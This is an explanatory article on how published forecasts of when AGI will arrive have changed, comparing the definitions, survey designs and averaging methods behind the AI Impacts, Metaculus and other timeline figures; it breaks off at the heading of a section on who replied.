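# How estimates of when AGI will arrive have shortened, and what the surveys and reports show

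## What is being forecast and how a change is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Published estimates, which people in the field call timelines, come from AI researchers who answer surveys, forecasters on public websites, small groups that build mathematical models, and the heads of AI companies. Most of those who publish timelines have shortened them since about 2020.

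Estimates shortened most on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who submits them into one forecast of a future event. In 2020 its forecasters put the first general AI system about 50 years away, and by the start of 2025 they put it about five years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and found that their estimates had shortened too. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outdo humans at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047.

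These two falls are hard to compare directly because the groups were forecasting different milestones. Also, one figure is the number of years remaining, while the other is a calendar date.

### The milestones

The narrowest milestone in common use is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. This definition covers one occupation at one kind of firm. Because it only compares two losses, a company could meet it while its engineers still did some of the work better than any AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published three months earlier, defines an automated coder more strictly, as one that can replace the whole coding staff.

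AGI itself requires much more breadth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, uses a definition close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter: systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". The AI Futures Project's forecasters use a more demanding definition, a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

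High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a still more demanding standard. Grace and colleagues, who ran their surveys through the research group AI Impacts, told respondents that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Read literally, "every task" includes wiring a house as well as writing software. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a much easier standard, machines that could handle most professions at least as well as a typical person.

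The AI Impacts surveys also cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation, judged by the same standard as HLMI. As defined, FAOL requires about as much as HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks. But in 2023, researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. This gap may come largely from the wording of the two questions.

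From least to most demanding, the definitions are the automated coder, AGI in OpenAI's sense, AGI in the AI Futures Project's sense, and then HLMI and FAOL, which are roughly level. Transformative AI has no fixed place in that order. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Machines that automated scientific research and little else might cause such a change well before any machine could do every job, but very capable machines might also exist for years without causing one. The Metaculus question is also hard to place. It has four conditions, including one on robotics. 80,000 Hours considers the robotics condition too strict and the question too lax in other respects, since a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

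The choice of definition matters more as the forecast dates get closer. A five-year difference between two milestones makes little difference to a forecast of 2070. But the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time to the median date. Cotra proposes three grades of automation for any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", machines could keep producing something without any people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming is mechanized but has not reached adequacy, because the machines would stand idle without people. On this scale, the 2026 wording of the automated coder describes parity in software engineering, and the 2025 wording describes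 something beyond parity.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people who agree on a definition of AGI can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A capability exists once some system has it, even if only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or ordinary work. Social change begins when productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states shift measurably and on a significant scale.

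Decades can separate a technology's arrival from its economic effects. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. Even so, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

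HLMI and FAOL are capability milestones, and Grace and colleagues put the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" into both definitions. Readers still confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey wording rules out, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents read it the same way. That misreading would push the FAOL dates later. The automated coder is also a capability milestone, but it is defined by a hypothetical choice, and no company has to lay anyone off for it to count. Transformative AI is the only one of these milestones defined by the social change itself.

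Many forecasts are also conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government forced a long pause and the event came later than those dates, the forecasts would not, strictly, have been wrong.

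### A forecast as a spread of years

A forecast that spreads probability over many possible arrival years describes a forecaster's beliefs better than a single year does. Adding up the probabilities from the present to a given year gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median date is the year in which this running total reaches 50%, and the 10% date is the year in which it reaches 10%.

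In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he puts the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away.

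Nearly all such forecasts are lopsided in this way, because the event cannot happen in the past but could be many decades away. In late 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date and more than fifty years before his 90% date.

Parts of the curve can move by different amounts because they reflect different beliefs. The 10% date depends mostly on whether a fast route to the milestone looks possible. The median also depends on how much weight a forecaster gives to slow routes and serious obstacles. If people who used to expect a century of work come to expect thirty years, the median can move much earlier while the 10% date barely changes. In December 2024, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave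 a 25% chance by July 2027, a 50% chance by January 2032 and a 75% chance by April 2043. By February 2025, those dates had moved to October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038. The 25% date moved about nine months earlier, the median 21 months and the 75% date five years.

The dates by which forecasters see a 10% and a 50% chance of a milestone can move in opposite directions. Between the 2016 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% date moved later, from 2025 to 2027.

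A forecast's median date can move later simply because time passes and the event does not happen. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance in the four years after that. Suppose January 2029 comes with no such system. The remaining 72% must then be rescaled to 100%. Half of 72 is 36, so the new median falls where the original cumulative probability reaches 28 + 36 = 64%, just after January 2033. The median has moved from 2030 to 2033, although the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet. A median that stays at the same date as the years pass is therefore a mild sign of a shorter timeline.

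### Two measures of shortening

People use "timelines have shortened" for two different things. The forecast date may have moved earlier, or the years remaining may have shrunk, which happens partly because time has passed. If a forecaster gives a median date M in year t, the years remaining are R = M − t. Between two forecasts, then,

change in R = change in M − years elapsed.

The AI Impacts medians for HLMI show how much depends on which measure a writer picks.

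| Survey year | Median date | Years remaining | Change in date | Change in years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1 year earlier | 7 fewer |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years earlier | 14 fewer |

The number of years remaining until the forecast date fell in both intervals. Between 2016 and 2022 it fell by seven, but six of those years had simply passed, and the forecast date moved only one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023 it fell by fourteen. One of those years had passed, and the other thirteen came from a change in the forecast, in the year after ChatGPT launched. The one-year move in the first interval is too small to interpret, because Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 median as 2059, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060, a shift as large as the whole movement since 2016.

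The date forecast on Metaculus also moved earlier. AGI was forecast to be 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070, and five years away in 2025, or about 2030. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that 45-year drop, and the change in the forecast date accounts for the other 40 or so.

In more recent Metaculus figures, timelines lengthened by one measure and shortened by another. The median was April 2030 in February 2025 and November 2030 in October 2026, so the date moved seven months later while the time remaining fell from a little over five years to about four. The median was later still between those two points, at about 2033 in early 2026 according to Sarma and colleagues. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives an account that fits this, describing a year in which many experts' timelines grew longer until a new generation of coding agents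 turned opinion around at the end of 2025.

A forecast date can also change without news about AI. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its forecasters' median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and they attributed more of that change to better modeling than to new evidence. Three months later, after coding had progressed faster than they expected, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

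A forecast date can also move later while the number of years remaining stays the same. A forecaster who always answers "twenty years from now" would have named 2036 in 2016 and 2043 in 2023. There is some evidence that the field as a whole has behaved like this. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. The dataset is small, and Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced another of the paper's findings, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, to a spreadsheet error.

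The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys shortened from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023. Had the researchers kept answering "45 years", the 2023 median would have been 2068 instead of 2047. However, 24 years is still just inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found. If researchers in later surveys keep answering "about 24 years", the forecast date will move one year later each year, as in the old pattern.

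## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have been answering questions about the date of human-level AI since at least 1972. They know the systems well, but Sarma and colleagues point out that this gives them no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell in advance whose dates to trust. Surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe, and of whether those beliefs have changed, than of when AGI will arrive. Measuring a change requires putting the same question to comparable groups more than once, but the early polls used different questions and very different groups of respondents.

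### Polls before 2016

In 1972, Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The respondents were more cautious than the field's public voices. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had written in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

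Two later polls show how much results can depend on who is asked. In 2006, 123 people at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, estimated when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. Opinion in the field had not changed that much in three years, but people who go to a conference on AGI mostly think that AGI is possible and worth working on.

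A larger poll from 2012 and 2013 has the same problem, but there the effect is visible in the results. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups the same questions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined by the easier standard of doing most professions as well as a typical worker. They were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

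| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
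| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Three of the four groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The pooled median was 2040 because the AGI conferences, which had by far the highest response rate, supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom summarized the result as "around 2040-2050", which is fairer than the pooled figure alone. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, though theirs are perhaps the opinions a reader would most want.

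### The 2016 survey

To avoid relying on conference attendees, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues invited everyone who had published a paper in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 (21%) replied. The sample may still be unrepresentative, since people who reply may differ from those who do not. But the invitations did not select for an interest in AGI, and later researchers can repeat the method with authors from another year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

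Some randomly chosen respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL). Within each group, a random half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within each of three set periods. Both formats produced three points on each respondent's curve of probability over time.

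Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged all the curves. The survey's median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave. If one researcher sees a 90% chance by 2040 and another sees 10%, their average for 2040 is 50%, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

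The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI, meaning machines able to do every task, by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. For FAOL, meaning machines able to do every job, the 10% date was 2036 and the 50% date was 2138, 122 years after the survey. The two forecasts came from different groups of randomly chosen researchers, and their 50% dates were 77 years apart.

Respondents also expected AI to outperform people at narrower tasks, including translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053. These dates suggest that they saw long creative work as nearly as hard for machines as surgery, and much harder than driving.

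The differences within the sample were larger than most of the changes that later surveys found. Researchers from Asia put HLMI about 30 years away on average, while North Americans put it about 74 years away. A survey's overall date can therefore change because a different mix of people replied, even if nobody changed their mind.

### The 2019 and 2022 surveys

In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, surveyed 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. They asked about human-level machine intelligence, defined as the point where machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. In the combined forecast, this had a 50% chance of happening by 2060.

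That is one year earlier than the 2016 date, but for an easier milestone, since the 2016 definition covered every task and also required the machines to be cheaper. A like-for-like comparison would, if anything, show the dates staying the same or moving slightly later between 2016 and 2019.

Zhang and colleagues also recontacted participants from 2016, and 49 answered again. Each repeat answer is more informative than a new one because it shows whether a person has changed their mind, whereas a change between two separate samples might only mean that different people replied. But individual answers range from a few years to centuries, so with only 49 respondents, a handful of extreme replies could move the average by decades. In the study's broader comparison, newly contacted researchers and the 2016 respondents held similar beliefs about progress toward advanced AI. The Longitudinal Expert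 AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, later adopted the approach of returning to the same people.

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It contacted about 4,270 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave the first results in August. The 50% date for HLMI was 2059, or 37 years away. Grace described this timeline as about eight years shorter than the 45 years estimated in 2016, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

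The paper on the next round gives a date of 2060 for the same answers, after the team made small changes to its code and data cleaning. The median is the point where an average of hundreds of fitted curves crosses 50%, so such changes can move it into a different year. The 2060 date is better for comparisons with 2023 because the team calculated both dates in the same way.

The FAOL answers, by contrast, suggested that AI researchers' timelines were getting longer. The 50% date for full automation moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey. Grace acknowledged in the August post that reporting the HLMI date without the FAOL answers gave a biased picture.

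That shift should be given limited weight, because the date is more than a century away. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for set periods within the next several decades, so their curves beyond that are extrapolated. Language models improved enormously between 2016 and 2022, but the three samples of machine learning researchers surveyed in that period put a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI at 2061, 2060 and 2060.

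### The 2023 round

The change came a year later, in the third AI Impacts survey, which ran in October 2023. The team kept the questions nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but invited people who had published at six venues instead of two, adding conferences that cover AI more broadly and a leading journal. It offered each participant $50. About 15% of those invited replied, or 2,778 researchers, and most of the groups the team compared responded at similar rates.

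The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. For FAOL it moved from 2164 to 2116, which more than reversed the rise between 2016 and 2022. The 10% dates were slightly later than in 2016, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Researchers had mainly lowered the probability they gave to a very long wait.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved earlier in 21 cases and later in 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Part of the reason is that a task expected in eight years cannot move thirteen years earlier, as the HLMI forecast did. But the shift was also proportionally smaller. The expected wait for HLMI fell 37% between the two surveys, from 38 years to 24. The same percentage cut would have reduced a ten-year wait to 6.3 years and moved the date from 2032 to about 2029. That is about three times the average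 shift for the tasks.

There are a few possible explanations. Researchers may have seen in ChatGPT and GPT-4 a generality that mattered more for HLMI than for any single task on the list. Or they may have thought harder about specific tasks than about "every task", so their general mood about AI affected the broader answer more. The wider pool of respondents could also have contributed, but only if it affected the broad questions much more than the narrow ones. If the second explanation is right, the survey's most quoted number is also the one most sensitive to the news, which should worry anyone who relies on it.

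The combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of building a payment processing website from scratch, producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) without help. In the same survey, the 50% date for automating every occupation was nearly ninety years later.

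### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts carried out a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the respondents had published at top AI venues. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but it also lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

The rest of the report's title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the dates moved earlier again. But AI Impacts does not give a median HLMI year with the phrase in its summary, and a title is weak evidence of how much the dates moved or for which milestones. A new date before 2047 would confirm the shift, since an unchanged wait of 24 years would have taken it to 2048. For now, 2047 remains the last firm figure in the series.

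Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that respondents in the round gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the forecast.

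The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the series. HLMI covers every task, including research mathematics, so it cannot arrive before machines are at least as good at hard mathematics as the best people. Yet the 50% date for HLMI in the 2023 round was 2047, seven years earlier than the date researchers gave a year later for this one mathematical feat. The two dates could both be right if machines surpassed human mathematicians but still needed years to solve a problem that had defeated everyone. It seems more likely that researchers answer broad and narrow questions differently, much as they do with HLMI and FAOL.

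This round was published in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old, so it reflects what researchers thought about two years after ChatGPT rather than their views in 2026. AI Impacts had still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025. The answers predate the coding agents of late 2025 that, in Wiblin's account, turned expert opinion around. No later round of the series has come out.

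### Surveys that did not ask for a date

People who argue for long timelines often cite a different survey. A panel on the future of AI research, set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed the wider research community for its March 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Scaling means using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods. Voss links the doubts to diminishing returns from hardware and a limited supply of high-quality training data.

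This forecast is about a method and gives no date. Someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI soon, because they expect new ideas to arrive soon. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI within ten years and a separate 40% chance that some new method will. That researcher would tell the AAAI panel that scaling is unlikely to succeed. But if the two chances are independent, there is a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that neither works, and so a 58% chance of AGI within the decade. In a survey like those of AI Impacts, the same researcher's median would be less than ten years away.

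Conversely, a researcher might be sure that scaling will eventually work but expect it to take until 2070 for chips to become cheap enough. That researcher would count as an optimist in the AAAI survey.

Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data; reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results; giving it more computing time for each problem; and agent scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. In early 2025, one researcher might have considered all four current, while another might have thought of scaling as pretraining alone and considered the rest new ideas. These two could have given opposite answers even if they expected the same future developments.

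The 76% figure gives some information about dates, because most respondents thought AGI would require more than a continuation of current methods, and people who think so usually expect a longer wait. But the figure cannot be converted into a median date, and it is consistent with a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. A researcher who expected one or two important discoveries over the next twenty years could have given both answers.

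The main finding of a survey reported in November 2026 was that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This finding doesn't show when they expect AGI to arrive. Some of those who want to slow down probably expect powerful AI soon, but others may want more time because of the harm they see from existing systems, or because they think any date is too early without better safety methods.

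### The surveys side by side

The table below lists the surveys with a 50% date in the order researchers answered them, along with the December 2024 round. Michie's figure is the middle choice from a list, and the others are dates for a 50% chance. The Müller and Bostrom figure covers all four groups together.

The forecast dates do not get steadily earlier. Between 2013 and 2016 they moved 21 years later, from 2040 to 2061. Müller and Bostrom, whose survey produced the 2040 date, had asked about an easier milestone, and many of their replies came from people at AGI conferences. The later date is therefore not evidence that the field lost confidence in those three years, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. For the same reasons, the 2047 date from 2023 is not evidence that researchers had become more cautious than they were in 2012.

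Only the three AI Impacts surveys with published medians share both their definitions and their method of choosing respondents, although the 2023 survey drew on more venues. Nearly all of the change in their HLMI dates came between 2022 and 2023, so the evidence that AI researchers as a group have shortened their timelines comes mainly from those two surveys. The FAOL date also moved earlier between them, as did the dates for two thirds of the individual tasks. But the FAOL date had moved later between 2016 and 2022, and although it moved 22 years earlier overall from 2016 to 2023, it remained in the 22nd century.

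| Survey | Year asked | Respondents | Milestone | Median date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| Baum and colleagues | 2009 | 21 | Human-level AI | 2040 | 31 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | HLMI, easier definition | 2040 | 27–28 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | FAOL | 2138 | 122 |
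| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | – | – |

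## How wording, sampling and averaging affect the survey dates

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in several steps. They made a reasonable choice at each step, but other reasonable choices would have changed the date, some by decades and some hardly at all.

### How the calculation works

In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave usable answers about HLMI. As in 2016, about half gave years for set probabilities (the "fixed-probabilities" format), and the rest gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" format).

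The smooth curve that the team fitted to each person's three answers was a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Two numbers, its shape and its scale, determine it completely, and the team chose the pair that brought the curve as close as possible to the three answers. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's fitted chance that HLMI arrives within t years, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for n respondents, then the combined forecast is

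F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Some respondents wrote "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Because the method averages probabilities, each of these answers only adds a curve that stays close to zero, and a larger number would have made no difference. Averaging the years themselves would have given a useless result. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance 70 years away, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

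### A worked example

Suppose three researchers, A, B and C, answer in 2023, and their 50% points are 10, 20 and 200 years away. If each forecast follows a gamma curve with a shape of one, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is that researcher's 50% point.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
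| Researcher B | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Researcher C | 30 | 200 | 664 |
| Average of the three curves | 3 | 25.5 | 347 |
| Median respondent | 3 | 20 | 66 |

A gives a 75% chance that HLMI will have arrived after 20 years, B gives 50% and C gives about 7%. The combined forecast is the average, 44%, and it reaches 50% after 25.5 years, in about 2048. B, the median respondent, reaches 50% in 2043.

If C had answered "never", the average would have reached 50% after 29 years, while the median respondent's date would still be 2043. Averaging can also make the date earlier. If B had said 60 years instead of 20, the average would have reached 50% after about 45 years, well before B's date.

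The two methods differ most at the 90% date, because one respondent in three with a late forecast can delay the averaged date by centuries. A and B are both practically certain that HLMI has arrived by then, so the average reaches 90% only when C reaches 70%, which takes 347 years.

Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the real answers. The average gives a higher chance of arrival in the near future than the median respondent does, and a lower chance of arrival by distant dates. Respondents were split on FAOL. One large group's curves put the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another's put it near 100%. The published FAOL date of 2116 therefore lies between the two groups' forecasts, and few researchers may actually hold the view it seems to represent.

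### Two formats and two questions

The choice of question format alone changes the HLMI date by 17 years. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the fixed-years group's forecast reached 50% in 2057. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the 2047 date.

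The effect is visible before any curve fitting. The median fixed-probabilities answer put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, but the median fixed-years answer gave only a 30% chance within 20 years. Perhaps people who are unsure choose a number that looks moderate, and both "20 years" and "30%" do. Answers about retail salespeople show the same effect. Half of the fixed-years group gave machines a 50% chance or less of being able to replace them by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or later, according to Adamczewski.

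Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. The two 50% dates were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023 (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations), so the gap is not specific to one sample.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons why respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, but do not choose between them. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when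 they read "tasks".

The disruption clause is unlikely to explain much of the 69-year gap, because respondents would have to expect an enormous interruption to science. The sequence of questions is a more plausible cause. If it is the main one, it isn't clear which date is more reliable, because working through examples could correct a careless first answer or focus respondents on the hardest cases.

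Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so a straight line should overestimate the wait. However, human-level performance in most research areas would not necessarily mean human-level performance at everything, so these answers support the earlier date only weakly.

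Wording can also affect a date when forecasters are asked to assume that the event will happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI. The researchers asked experts for the chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80%, so a forecaster who gave both median answers would see only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

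### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024 Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers with four changes to the method. The most consequential was to treat HLMI, which asks about tasks, and FAOL, which asks about occupations, as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. More people had answered about tasks, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give the two wordings equal weight.

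The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number and, given two, will choose the one they like. To check this, Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits the way the 2047 figure has circulated.

However, if respondents understood the two questions differently, pooling their answers produces a date that answers neither question. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

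The second change was to use the median of the individual curves instead of their average. Adamczewski rates the confidence in this change as "very low" and calls the original average a reasonable option. Averaging probabilities barely distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. When each is paired with a second forecast of 10%, the averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0%, which gives more weight to the more extreme forecast, but this method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

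Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance was 99.98% on the fitted curve. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Curves that pass exactly through all three points still produced almost the same combined forecast, so the gamma distribution, which looks like the most arbitrary part of the method, has almost no influence on the published dates.

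| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, occupations (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure for occupations under the original method is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. The pooled 50% date is 2073. Most of the move from 2047 must come from pooling, because when Adamczewski analyzed tasks and occupations separately, the new method gave 50% dates very similar to the old ones. The pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than both of the original 80% dates, so averaging the two original curves could not have produced it. It comes from using the median, which stops the respondents who expect the latest dates from pulling down the combined probability, as C did in the worked example.

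The last change, and the one in which Adamczewski has most confidence, was to show how much respondents disagree. The original charts had a band around the combined forecast that showed how precisely the team had measured the average. The band was narrow because there were thousands of respondents, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski instead plots the middle half of the individual curves, which for automation by 2048 runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Adamczewski recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single median year.

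*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a January 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to these later dates. They are later than the HLMI figures that most people quote, but not because researchers had changed their minds. Comparing the pooled date of 2073 with the 2022 survey's HLMI date of 2060 makes timelines appear to have lengthened by 13 years, when the HLMI date had actually moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

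### Who replied

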